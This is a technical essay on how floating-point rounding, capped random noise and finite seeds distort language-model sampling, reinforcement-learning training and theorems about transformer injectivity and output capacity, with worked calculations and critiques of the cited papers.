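Suppose the uniform numbers run from 2⁻²⁴ to 1 − 2⁻²⁴. Since −ln(1 − x) is almost exactly x for small x, the largest possible noise is

−ln(−ln(1 − 2⁻²⁴)) ≈ −ln(2⁻²⁴) = 24 ln 2 ≈ 16.64,

and the smallest is

−ln(−ln(2⁻²⁴)) = −ln(24 ln 2) ≈ −2.81.

The largest and smallest random draws a token can receive differ by about 19.45 nats. If a token's log-probability is further than that below the top token's, the sampler can never draw it. The model assigns such a token a positive probability of less than one in 280 million, so 100,000 of them would together have at most 0.036 per cent of the probability. In float64, with 2⁻⁵³ in place of 2⁻²⁴, the limit is about 40.3 nats.

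Distortion begins somewhat earlier. A cap on the noise means that no waiting time can be shorter than c = 2⁻²⁴. An exponential waiting time has no memory, so if we know that it exceeds c, the rest is a fresh exponential waiting time. Each token therefore starts the race late, by c/p. The probability that no other token finishes before a rare token has even started is about e^(−c/p), which gives

actual probability ≈ p × e^(−c/p).

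A token that should appear once in a million draws loses 6 per cent of its probability, and one that should appear once in 100 million loses 99.7 per cent. Zheng and colleagues proved an exact formula for any number of tokens, in which the cap always increases the ratio between a larger probability and a smaller one, much as a lower temperature would.

The limit changes if u can equal 0. A token whose u is 0 gets noise of minus infinity, so even the top token would lose to any token with a finite score. If all the others are more than 19.45 nats below the top token, one of them wins whenever the top token's u is 0, about once in 16.8 million draws. A token 50 nats below should win only once in about 5 × 10²¹ draws, so a token that was unreachable becomes far too likely. If two tokens are near the top, a distant token can win only when u is 0 for both, about once in 280 trillion draws.

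It is much worse if u can equal 1, because the noise is then plus infinity and the token wins whatever its logit. Ruiz and colleagues warn against both values and give a recipe for avoiding them when a library doesn't do so itself. It takes a random whole number r from 0 to 2³² − 1 and sets

u = (r + 1)/(2³² + 1).

As a real number, u is always strictly between 0 and 1, but if the software stores it in float32, the 128 largest values of r give a u that rounds to exactly 1. This affects only one draw in 34 million, but Gumbel-max makes a separate draw for each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary, so an arbitrary token would be selected about once every 221 steps. The tested software presumably avoids this, since its accuracy on mathematics questions matched the ordinary sampler's.

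### Masked diffusion models

A *masked diffusion model* starts with a text of all blanks and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order. At each step, the sampler either writes a token or leaves the position blank, separately for each blank. In the usual scheme with equal steps, it fills a given blank with probability 1/k when k steps remain. So if the model gives a token probability q at that position, the sampler writes that token at this step with a probability of only q/k.

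The cap matters here, although it hardly matters in ordinary decoding. Putting q/k into the formula above shows that the token keeps about e^(−ck/q) of its proper chance. With 2,048 steps remaining, ck is 2⁻¹³, or 1/8,192. A token with q = 1/8,192 then keeps only 37 per cent of its chance, and one with q = 1/1,000 keeps 89 per cent. In ordinary decoding, a token drops to 37 per cent of its chance only if its probability is about one in 17 million. Zheng and colleagues also point out that the sampler no longer fills all blanks at the same rate. It tends to first fill the blanks where the model is confident, which makes the text even less varied.

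Researchers had reported that these models could outperform ordinary language models with enough steps. The researchers judged the texts by *generative perplexity*, a measure of how predictable the text is to another model, GPT-2 Large. Lower scores count as better, but repetitive text also scores low. When Zheng and colleagues used around 50,000 steps, the score fell below 15, and part of one text consisted largely of the word "lane".

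They then generated eight texts in 2,048 steps with each of three samplers. The third used 64-bit numbers but capped the noise at the float32 limit. Entropy measures how varied the tokens in a text are.

| Sampler | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit cap | 28.64 | 5.12 |

An entropy of 5.17 corresponds to about 176 equally common tokens and 5.66 to about 287, so the difference is larger than it looks. Eight texts per sampler is a small sample, but imposing the cap on the 64-bit sampler lowered both perplexity and entropy slightly more than switching to 32-bit numbers did, which is strong evidence that the cap caused the change. With 64-bit sampling, the diffusion models' perplexity was around 100, while comparable ordinary models scored below 40. The diffusion models' reported advantage had come from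 rounding and from a measure that counted its effects as improvements.

Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem when ordinary models draw one token at a time in 32 bits, or with their own sampler for diffusion models. Their sampler first chooses when and where to fill the next blank, then draws a token for it. It never divides the tokens' probabilities by the number of steps, so they stay well above the range where the cap matters.

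Generative perplexity can also hide a loss of rare words that the cap didn't cause. *GRAFT* (Yang and Pan, 2026) studied ELF, a family of diffusion models that averages over candidate words at each step and chooses words only at the end. As the number of steps rose from 16 to 64, the smallest model's perplexity improved from 44.5 to 19.0, while its repetition of four-word sequences rose twelvefold. The largest model used the rarest words at only 0.30 times the human rate. Many of these words still had substantial probability part-way through generation, but the averaging favoured more common words. By contrast, when Yang and Pan changed only GPT-2's decoding rule, its use of rare words rose from zero to 1.27 times the human rate.

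### Drawing an item with probability zero

Sampling code can also return a token whose probability is exactly zero. Inverse-CDF sampling draws a random number u from 0 to 1, adds up the token probabilities in order, and returns the first token at which the running total reaches u. If a mask excludes the first token in the vocabulary and u is 0, the running total at that token already equals u, so the sampler returns the masked token. Requiring the total to exceed u prevents this, but rounding can leave the final total slightly below 1, and if u is above that total, the sampler selects no token.

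Gumbel-max has a similar weakness. If a grammar allows only one token and the random number u drawn for that token is 0, every token's score is minus infinity. A search for the highest score that breaks ties by position then returns the first token in the vocabulary, even if the grammar forbids it. When only one token is allowed, this would happen about once in 16.8 million draws.

In the exponential race, a waiting time of 0 is dangerous. Dividing a positive probability by it gives infinity, and dividing a zero probability by it gives 0/0, which the computer stores as "not a number" and some search routines rank above everything else. An exponential distribution gives the exact value 0 a probability of zero, so whether its range includes 0 makes no difference mathematically, but it does matter in software. The PyTorch 2.2 documentation for *torch.Tensor.exponential_* guarantees that the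 function never returns zero, and warns that the library's separate `Exponential` distribution can.

Older versions of PyTorch sometimes drew items with probability zero. In *Bad behavior of `.multinomial()` function?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a programmer masked the actions a model had already taken, but the sampler still repeated some, with a relative frequency of 0.00043 in a run of 100,000. Another participant checked that the masked probabilities were exactly zero and reproduced the fault on two machines with version 0.3. It occurred on GPUs when the logits ranged from −10 to 10, but not when the range was ten times narrower or wider. Version 0.4 included a fix, which one participant described as incomplete.

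The notes to a later fix, PyTorch's *multinomial* patch number 16075, describe one way this can happen. The code identified items with probability zero by checking whether they left the running total unchanged. But a GPU computes many totals in parallel and may group the additions differently, so two totals that should be equal can differ by a rounding error. An item with probability zero can then appear to have a small positive probability, and a total can be lower than the one before it. The patch made the code check each item's probability directly.

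Another patch, PyTorch's *Fix multinomial CUDA misalignment and non-deterministic behavior (#55364)*, moved the totals from float16 to float32. According to its notes, the totals could still decrease in float32, so the patch also changed how parallel threads write their results, to make the outcome repeatable.

Drawing several items *without replacement*, so that none comes up twice, can fail for a simpler reason. If a program requests three items and only one has a positive weight, there is no correct answer. PyTorch used to fill the remaining places with item 0, even if that item had zero weight, until its *Multinomial raise error (#12490)* replaced this with an error message. But version 1.8.1 again accepted requests for three or four items when only two of four weights were positive, according to another forum thread, *Bug with torch.multinomial*.

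A possible cause is the faster method for draws without replacement that PyTorch's *torch.multinomial : fast-path for replacement=False (#39636)* introduced. It ranks every item, so items with weight zero come last but could still be drawn if a program requests too many. The version 2.14 documentation for PyTorch's *torch.multinomial* tells users to request fewer items than there are nonzero weights, but its own example draws two items from two nonzero weights, so the rule presumably means "no more than". This problem doesn't affect a language model that draws one token at a time. A program that must never write a forbidden token could still check each drawn token against the mask, which takes very little computation.

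### Finitely many seeds

The uniform numbers come from a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that computes each number from an internal state and then updates the state by a fixed rule. The state has finitely many bits, so there are finitely many states and the sequence must eventually repeat. A *seed* sets the starting state. If the model always computes the same logits from the same text, the prompt and the seed determine the whole output.

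A sampler with a 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion starting points, so it can produce at most that many different texts for a given prompt. Consider a continuation of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.1 given the ones before it. Its probability is 10⁻²⁰, and the expected number of seeds that produce it is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The program therefore almost certainly can't produce this text, even though the model gives it positive probability and every token in it is a common choice. With 64-bit seeds, the chance that at least one seed produces it is about 17 per cent.

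Nobody could detect by sampling that one such text was missing, but repeats are easier to notice. When a PyTorch user had `torch.multinomial` shuffle 26 letters a million times, 207 of the results repeated earlier ones. A perfect shuffle should have produced no repeats, because 26 letters have 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders. If N results are equally likely, n draws produce about n²/(2N) repeats on average, so 207 repeats correspond to about 2.4 billion possible results, the same order of magnitude as the number of 32-bit seeds. Other users traced the fault to code that seeded one generator with a 32-bit number from another. A different shuffling function in the same library produced no repeats.

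### When two machines assign different probabilities

"The probabilities the model assigns" can also differ between machines that hold the same weights, because rounding and the order of additions affect the logits. This matters in reinforcement learning, where some machines often generate answers while others, the trainers, use them to update the weights. Write q for the probabilities on the generating machine and p for the trainer's. If every answer earned the same reward, there would be nothing to learn, and with tokens drawn from p the average update is indeed zero, because

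Σᵥ pᵥ ∇ log pᵥ = 0,

where the sum runs over all tokens v and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. With tokens drawn from q, the average is Σᵥ qᵥ ∇ log pᵥ, which pulls the trained model towards the generating machine's errors.

In *Gumbel Substitution*, Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) propose a remedy based on Gumbel-max. At each position, the sampler and the trainer use the same noise. The trainer computes which token it would have drawn after the same preceding text, and if this differs from the token it received, it trains on its own token instead. Given the preceding text, that token is an exact draw from the trainer's distribution p, so the pull towards the sampler's distribution q disappears on average, although the texts themselves still come from q.

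The choice of sampler affects how often the two machines disagree. The table below shows the share of the probability that would have to move to turn q into p, followed by each method's rate of disagreement. It covers only positions where no token had a probability of 0.99 or more.

| Generating machine | Difference between p and q | Disagreement, inverse-CDF | Disagreement, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
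| Last layer in float32 | 0.44% | 2.18% | 0.85% |
| Last layer in bfloat16 | 1.22% | 3.73% | 1.55% |
| Weights in 8 bits | 3.18% | 8.06% | 3.88% |

The second column gives a lower bound on how often any method disagrees. Inverse-CDF sampling disagrees more often because small errors in many unlikely tokens add up in the running totals and shift the boundaries of the likely ones. In Gumbel-max, an error in one logit changes only that token's score.

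Fanucci and El Hassani also report a training run from October and November 2026, with a model of 9 billion weights and 15.75 billion training tokens from 161 accounts. The machines agreed at 97.9 per cent of the positions where the choice was open, and the trainer replaced 1.21 per cent of all tokens. Fanucci and El Hassani have an interest in showing that the method works, because they operate Reliquary, the network they used for the run, which pays other people to generate the answers.

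Rounding explains only part of the 1.21 per cent, because the generating machines were also using weights that were 2.3 updates old on average. The figure also leaves out answers that the system rejected for having too much disagreement. A cleaner measurement comes from recomputing 8.6 million positions with the same weights and noise, changing only the precision of the last layer. Using float32 and bfloat16 gave different tokens at 0.56 per cent of positions, or about one in 180.

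The harm from such differences depends on their size. In tests with a smaller model, old weights and added noise made the machines differ at about a tenth of the open positions. In two runs at the higher of two learning rates, uncorrected training collapsed after 41 and 44 steps, while training with substitution remained stable. With a realistic 8-bit generating machine, uncorrected training did not collapse within 120 steps, and its average reward was about 0.05 higher than with substitution. The large run had no uncorrected version for comparison, so it shows that the system can train a model but not that substitution was necessary.

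Truncated sampling can turn a small difference between the generating machine and the trainer into a probability of exactly zero. If a token ranks twentieth on the generating machine and twenty-first on the trainer, top-k sampling with k = 20 gives it a positive probability on the first and zero on the second. Many training methods use the ratio or the logarithm of these probabilities, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Fanucci and El Hassani avoided the problem by training without truncation. They cite another group that kept truncation but had the trainer reuse the generating machine's list of permitted tokens.

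## Do theorems about almost all weights hold for deployed models?

Theorems about almost all weights do not automatically hold for deployed models. They treat a model's weights as real numbers from a continuous distribution, but a deployed model has fixed weights from a finite set and rounds its results as it runs. One example is the theorem that different prompts almost surely give a language model different internal states. Searches through billions of pairs of prompts are consistent with it, but a simple counting argument shows that it must fail on real hardware once prompts are a few thousand tokens long.

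*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved the theorem for *transformers*, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer computes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, for each token in the prompt and updates these lists layer by layer. The last token's final state alone determines the probabilities of the next token, so two prompts with the same final state for their last token would get the same probabilities. A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs, so the function from prompts to these final states is injective if no two prompts share one.

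### Why a collision has probability zero

Take two different prompts, s and s′, and write r(s; θ) for the last-token state that s produces when the weights are θ. The squared distance between the two states,

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

is zero exactly when the prompts collide. The proof keeps the prompts fixed and asks for which weights D is zero.

It begins by showing that D is *real-analytic*, which means that D equals a power series near every point. Any finite combination of sums, products, exponentials and quotients with nonzero denominators is real-analytic. A transformer is such a combination if its activation functions are also analytic, as tanh and the widely used GELU are.

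A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. To see why for a single weight, suppose that some point has other zeros arbitrarily close to it. The function and all its derivatives must then be zero at that point, so its power series there is zero and the function is zero along the whole line. If there is no such point, the zeros can be listed, and a set that can be listed has measure zero. With more weights, the zeros can form curves and surfaces, but these have no volume. The result can fail for functions that are not analytic, such as the rectified linear unit, which is zero on half the line but not everywhere.

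The proof still needs one choice of weights for which D is not zero. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues set all the layers' weights to zero. The last state is then the sum of a vector for the last token and a vector for its position, and they choose these vectors so that the sum differs between the two prompts. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one *attention head*, a component that lets one position draw on others, so that the last position takes nearly all its information from the first place where the prompts differ. A model with these weights would be useless, but a single point where D is not zero is enough to show that D is zero only on a set of measure zero.

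If the distribution of the random initial weights has a density, the probability that D(θ) = 0 is zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to any given length, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

Training then changes the weights. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error that training tries to reduce and η is the step size. Even if the weights had a density before the step, they may not have one after it. For example, if a model had a single weight, with L(θ) = θ²/2 and η = 1, the gradient would be θ, so one step would move every starting weight to θ − θ = 0 and turn a continuous distribution into an atom at 0.

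To rule this out, Nikolaou and colleagues look at the determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks small volumes. The determinant is an analytic function of the weights, so again they need only one point where it isn't zero. They choose the point where every weight is zero. From the eigenvalues they calculate there, the determinant is

(1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ,

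where d is the number of entries in the hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the distribution that the model is supposed to predict. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Almost everywhere, then, a step stretches or bends small regions without flattening them, and a distribution with a density still has one afterwards. This holds for any finite number of steps.

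### What the proof assumes

The theorem has these conditions:

- The vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length.
- Activation functions are analytic, and a small positive constant keeps the normalisation steps from dividing by zero.
- Hidden states have at least four entries, and every layer has at least one attention head.
- The initial weights, taken together, have a density.
- Training consists of finitely many gradient steps with sizes between 0 and 1.
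- All arithmetic is exact.

Most current language models meet the first three conditions. The fourth often fails because developers commonly start some weights at fixed values, such as 0 for the constants added in each layer (the *biases*) and 1 for the scales used in normalisation. The distribution of all the weights together then has no density. The argument about initial weights probably still works for the remaining weights, since the two constructions above work with those fixed values. The argument about training would need more work, because it assumes every weight is random from the start.

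The fifth condition excludes Adam, a more elaborate method that developers often use instead of plain gradient descent. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to smooth methods of this kind, provided that their steps don't flatten regions either. It doesn't cover low-precision updates or clipping, which caps large gradients or weights.

Even under ideal conditions, the theorem is about hidden states, not the model's output. Another normalisation step comes between the last hidden state and the logits, and different logits can still give the same top token.

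### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and a mixed collection called The Pile. They compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. They found no collisions in any layer of any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end.

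They then searched where collisions seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended each token in the vocabulary in turn to each prompt, and compared all the resulting states for the same prompt. Again they found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs for each model, which is correct for Gemma 3, with its vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. GPT-2, the other model in this test, has 50,257 tokens and would give only about 12.6 billion pairs.

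*Quantisation* stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights of three models to 8 bits (INT8) and 4 bits (FP4) and measured the smallest distance in the last layer:

| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

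There were still no collisions. The paper describes quantisation as more than doubling the smallest distance, but with 4-bit weights that distance grew by a factor of only 1.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Mistral. The 32-bit figure for Llama is also twice the 0.620 reported for the same layer in the first test, and the paper does not explain the difference.

A network whose weights can each take only a few values can still produce a great many different states, because it adds up thousands of products. Rounding the states themselves could cause collisions more directly, by making two different states identical. Von Strauss tested this on up to 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages. With the Llama and Qwen models running in bfloat16, no two stored states were identical in every bit. Rounding each entry of the states to 8 bits produced no collisions either. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713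 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of them in the deeper layers.

The rounding method probably accounts for many of these collisions. Von Strauss rounded each layer's states to evenly spaced values, over a range wide enough for the largest entry in any state. If that entry has size R, the 4-bit spacing is 2R/15, so every entry smaller than R/15 in size becomes zero. A few very large entries can therefore cause most of the others to round to zero. Von Strauss notes that outliers may have widened the spacing and that finer scales could reduce the distortion. Von Strauss also ran the models at normal precision and rounded only saved copies of the states, so the 1,713 collisions do not show how often a model that computes in 4 bits would give two prompts the same state.

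### The storable weights have measure zero

These tests are necessary because the theorem does not directly imply anything about models run on a computer. The weight settings that a computer can store in floating point form a set of measure zero. The theorem allows collisions on a set of measure zero, which could in principle include every setting a computer can store.

For example, every finite bfloat16 number is a whole multiple of 2⁻¹³³, the smallest positive one. The function

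sin(2¹³³ πx)

is analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Yet it is zero at every finite bfloat16 number. Nobody would expect a language model to behave like this function, but the proof uses only the fact that D is analytic and not zero everywhere, and the sine function has both properties.

*On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) raises the same objection to another family of theorems. Earlier work had proved that automatic differentiation, the general method behind backpropagation, is correct for almost all real inputs. The paper shows that for some programs, the exceptions include every number a computer can store. The expression ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x) equals x − c, so its slope is 1, but the software computes a slope of 0 at x = c because it uses 0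 for the slope of ReLU at zero. Adding together one such expression for every storable number c gives a program whose computed slope is wrong at all of them. Multiplying the expressions by large enough constants makes the error as large as one likes.

The argument about gradient steps also fails when training runs on a computer. Von Strauss points out that the weights then move on what is effectively a finite grid, where there is no density to preserve. Rounding also makes the network a step function of its weights, which is not analytic. So the proof's conclusion does not directly apply to a deployed model, and its premises do not hold for one either.

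### Why collisions must exist

Suppose the last-token state has 4,096 entries, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and the software stores each in 16 bits. The state then has 65,536 bits and at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token in a prompt contributes log₂ 128,000 ≈ 16.97 bits. The number of prompts of length K exceeds the number of states when

16.97 × K > 65,536,

which first happens at K = 3,863. At that length, at least two prompts must have the same last-token state, whatever the weights are and however the developers trained the model. With 32-bit entries, the same happens at 7,726 tokens. Many current models accept far longer prompts.

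Collisions become extremely numerous as prompts get longer. There are about 2¹³⁵⁷²⁶ prompts of 8,000 tokens, so an average of at least 2⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts share each 16-bit state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish. If readable text carried about 4 bits per token, readable prompts would not outnumber the states until they were around 16,000 tokens long. Exact arithmetic avoids the problem because a single real number has infinitely many digits and could encode a prompt of any length.

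The searches found no collisions because they compared very few prompts relative to the number of possible states. If states were spread evenly over N values, 5 billion pairs would produce 5 billion/N matches on average. Even if only 64 of the 65,536 bits varied, the chance of a match would be about 1 in 4 billion. The average would reach one match only if the states were confined to about 5 billion values, roughly the number that 32 bits can represent. The searches therefore rule out a severe loss of information on ordinary text, but they would almost certainly find nothing whether or not longer prompts collide.

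Long, repetitive prompts are probably a better place to look for collisions. An attention head can average over all the positions in a prompt. Suppose one entry of the vectors being averaged is 1 for every "a" and 0 for a single "b" among n tokens. The average is then 1 − 1/n. In bfloat16, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻⁸, so the average rounds to 1 when n is more than 512, and the entry is the same as it would be without the "b". In float32, this would take about 33 million tokens. A full collision is much harder to get, because the difference must be rounded away in every entry of every head, but the difference gets smaller as the prompt gets longer.

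The count applies only to the last token's state. The states at all positions provide 65,536 bits per token, far more than the 17 needed to identify it. Nikolaou and colleagues used the states at all positions in one layer of GPT-2 Small to reconstruct 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, trying candidate tokens one position at a time.

### How far apart the states are

One way to make the theorem useful on a computer is to measure how far apart the states are, rather than check whether they are exactly equal. For a finite set of prompts, von Strauss defines the *margin* m as the smallest distance between any two of their states. If rounding moves every state by less than m/2, no two states can meet, because together they move less than the distance between them. If rounding can move states by m/2 or more, the two closest states could collide at the point halfway between them.

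Rounding to an even spacing δ moves each entry by at most δ/2, so it moves a state with d entries by at most √d × δ/2. Collisions are therefore impossible if

δ < m/√d.

For 4,096 entries, √d is 64. The smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues first reported for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B is 0.620, so the spacing would have to be below 0.0097. Bfloat16 has a spacing of 0.0078 between 1 and 2 and 0.0156 between 2 and 4, so the guarantee would cover those 100,000 prompts if every entry were between −2 and 2. With larger entries it might not. The condition is conservative because it covers the case where every rounding error pushes two states towards each other, and in practice many errors cancel.

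Von Strauss compared this condition with the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It held in every layer at 8 bits, where there were no collisions, and failed in the deeper layers at 4 bits, where collisions appeared. This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite guarantee that the 8-bit states are distinct, because the condition requires the smallest distance between any two states. Von Strauss used plotted margins based on the 1st percentile of the states' distances to their nearest neighbours, so about 1 per cent of the states have a closer neighbour than the plotted value.

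Margins can't rescue the theorem for all long prompts, even in exact arithmetic. If N states lie in a ball of radius r and are at least m apart, we can put a small ball of radius m/2 around each without any overlap. Comparing volumes gives N ≤ (1 + 2r/m)ᵈ, and therefore

m ≤ 2r / (N^(1/d) − 1).

If a state has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000⁴⁰⁹⁶ prompts of 4,096 tokens, so the margin is at most 2r/127,999. For prompts ten times as long, it is at most about 2r/10⁵¹. The real-number theorem still holds for these prompts, but some of the states it proves distinct are too close together for any practical computer to tell apart.

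On samples of real text, length has a much milder effect. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between states grew quickly for short prompts and then levelled off. Von Strauss found that margins, measured relative to the size of the states, were fairly stable from 16 to 512 tokens. But the smallest distances per differing token tended to fall as prompts got longer.

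### How likely is a near-collision?

One could also try to bound the probability that two states come within a small distance ε of each other. The theorem implies that this probability goes to zero as ε does, but it gives no rate, so we can't use it to determine whether ε = 0.001 is small enough.

Finding a rate requires knowing more about the density. Consider only the vectors that represent two tokens before the first layer of an untrained model, with independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation s. Each entry of their difference is Gaussian with standard deviation √2 × s, so it lies between −ε and ε with probability at most ε/(s√π). For the vectors to be within ε of each other, all d entries must do so, which gives

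P(distance ≤ ε) ≤ (ε/(s√π))ᵈ.

For s = 0.02, ε = 0.001 and d = 4,096, the bound is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. A vocabulary of 128,000 has about 8 billion pairs of tokens, so a near-collision among them is practically impossible. Proving a similar bound for a trained model would require tracking the density through every layer and every training step, which is much harder.

Von Strauss measured near-collisions instead. At normal precision, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a noticeable share of pairs within 0.01 of each other only in the early layers, and practically none within 0.0001. After 4-bit rounding, near-collisions occurred throughout the network and rose sharply in the last third of the layers. These frequencies describe one model and one sample of texts, but developers can repeat the measurement on their own model and texts to check whether a particular format is precise enough.

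### Counting weights instead of measuring them

Another solution is to prove theorems directly about the finite set of storable weights. Lee and colleagues do this for automatic differentiation, asking what fraction of all possible weight settings causes problems for it. They write M for the set of storable numbers and |M| for its size.

Their main results concern networks in which every unit has its own bias. For these networks, automatic differentiation gives the correct slope wherever one exists, so the only settings left to count are those at which the network has a corner and no slope. For a given input, the fraction of such settings is at most

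n/|M|,

where n is the total number of corners in the activation functions, one for each rectified linear unit. To see where the bound comes from, fix every weight except one unit's bias. The unit's input is some number plus the bias, so at most one of the |M| possible biases makes it exactly zero. Each unit therefore contributes at most 1/|M|, and n units contribute at most n/|M|. The argument is the same as for a continuous bias, with 1/|M| in place of zero.

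For 10,000 rectified linear units and 32-bit weights, the bound is about 2 in a million. With 16-bit weights, it rises to 15 per cent for the same number of units, and above 65,536 units it exceeds 1 and gives no information. Lee and colleagues prove that even at a corner, the software returns a reasonable generalised slope when every unit has its own bias.

The bound counts all weight settings equally, but training may favour some of them. The theorem also assumes that the network computes exactly, even though its weights are limited to storable numbers, so it does not count inputs that become zero through rounding. Such rounding probably produced the exact zeros in the ReLU experiments on handwritten digits.

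If a collision were described by a polynomial equation, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma would give a similar count, because a polynomial of total degree k that is not zero everywhere is zero for at most a fraction k/|M| of the settings. But a transformer's softmax contains exponentials, so D is not a polynomial, and the sine function above shows that no such bound holds for analytic functions in general. Once the states are rounded as well, long enough prompts outnumber the possible states, so the map from prompts to states cannot be injective.

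Hwang, Park and colleagues, in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, go further than Lee and colleagues by including rounding and overflow in the network's operations. They ask which functions from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs a network can represent. If the first layer gives two inputs the same output, no later layer can separate them, so the first layer must be able to separate all inputs. They prove that this is also enough, under mild conditions on the activation function. Networks with tanh can represent functions on all finite floating-point inputs, and those with ReLU or GELU can do so on all inputs smaller than an eighth of the largest number in the format. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

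### How many texts can a model produce?

Finite precision also limits how many texts a model can generate. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) count the texts that greedy decoding can produce from a prompt of m positions. Greedy decoding always gives the same text for the same prompt, so the number of texts can't exceed the number of prompts the model can distinguish.

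For ordinary prompts this is easy. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵐ prompts of m tokens, and therefore at most Vᵐ outputs. Meyer and colleagues consider *soft prompts*, in which each position holds d freely chosen numbers instead of a token's vector. If these numbers lie between −r and r and the model can't detect differences smaller than ε, the number of possible outputs is at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm).

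There are Vⁿ texts of n tokens, so some are out of reach when

n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

Beyond that length, each extra token divides the upper limit on the share of reachable texts by V. If each number in the soft prompt had 65,536 distinguishable values, then with d = 4,096 and V = 128,000 that length would be about 3,863 tokens per position. The calculation is the same as for colliding states, except that here the prompt limits the output.

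To test the formula, Meyer and colleagues kept a model's weights fixed and adjusted a soft prompt of one to five positions to try to make the model reproduce a chosen text. They tried 20 texts for each combination of prompt length and text length. The attempts almost always succeeded up to some text length, beyond which the success rate fell sharply. The text length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of positions. For Pythia-1B, a small open model, it grew by about 137 tokens per position.

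The theoretical limit was 7.8 to 20.4 times the measured capacity in the simplest version of the calculation, and 4.6 to 10.8 times in the most accurate version, which accounts for the uneven shape of the space the states occupy. The abstract describes the limit as within a factor of less than 10 of the measured capacity, but the ratio exceeds 10 for two of the seven models even in the most accurate version. The search may also have missed suitable prompts when it failed, so the true capacity could be closer to the limit.

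Meyer and colleagues also prove that the number of reachable texts is finite even if prompts can be arbitrarily long. This requires a stronger assumption, roughly that the model can't distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same distribution. They connect the result to an experiment in which models learned to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens but failed abruptly on longer ones. But the theorem's limit on length grows like (1 + 4r/ε)ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, the limit is far longer than any text a model could process, so the theorem can't explain failures within an ordinary context window. A simpler explanation is that the models were never trained on strings longer than 50 tokens.

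All these limits apply to greedy decoding. Meyer and colleagues make a correct remark about sampling later in their paper, but their introduction goes too far in saying that no prompt or "inference strategy" can produce an inaccessible text. If a text has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half, given the ones before it, so greedy decoding would choose every one. A text that greedy decoding can't produce from any prompt therefore has a probability of at most one half under sampling, but it need not be zero. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the model gives the text's next token a probability of 0.4 and some other token 0.5. Greedy decoding will never produce that text from this prompt, but ordinary sampling will produce it about once in 90 million attempts.

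## Does a model that stops with probability one always stop?

A language model that stops with probability one when it draws tokens from its own probabilities can still run forever under the software people use with it. This usually happens because the software never includes the token that ends the text among those it can pick. The model then keeps writing until it reaches a length limit, if there is one.

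### Endless texts

A model finishes a text by drawing an *end token*. If nothing forces it to draw one, the sample space has to include endless sequences of tokens as well as finite texts. We can list the finite texts by length, but there are too many endless sequences to list, because even with only two tokens they correspond to infinite runs of coin tosses, which are as numerous as the points of [0,1].

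Adding up the probabilities of single sequences therefore no longer works, just as it didn't for the points of [0,1]. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, use the same solution as for the uniform draw, but replace intervals with sets of sequences that begin with the same string. The probability of each set is the product of that string's token probabilities. Carathéodory's theorem then extends this rule to the other events we need, including "the text never ends".

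A model is *tight* if its text almost surely ends, meaning that the probability of the text continuing forever is zero. One small model in the paper is not tight. It starts with "a", and after each "a" it writes another "a" with probability 0.7, writes "b" with probability 0.2, or ends with probability 0.1. After a "b" it can only write more b's. Since the model is twice as likely to switch to "b" as to end, the text ends with probability 1/3 and otherwise continues forever. If the model could also end after each "b" with probability 0.1, it would be tight.

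### How fast the chance of ending can fall

Let pₜ be the probability that the text ends at step t, given that it hasn't ended before. The probability that it is still running after n steps is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If every pₜ is at least some c > 0, the probability that a text has not stopped after n tokens is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which tends to zero. With c = 0.001, for example, at most about one text in 22,000 has not stopped after 10,000 tokens.

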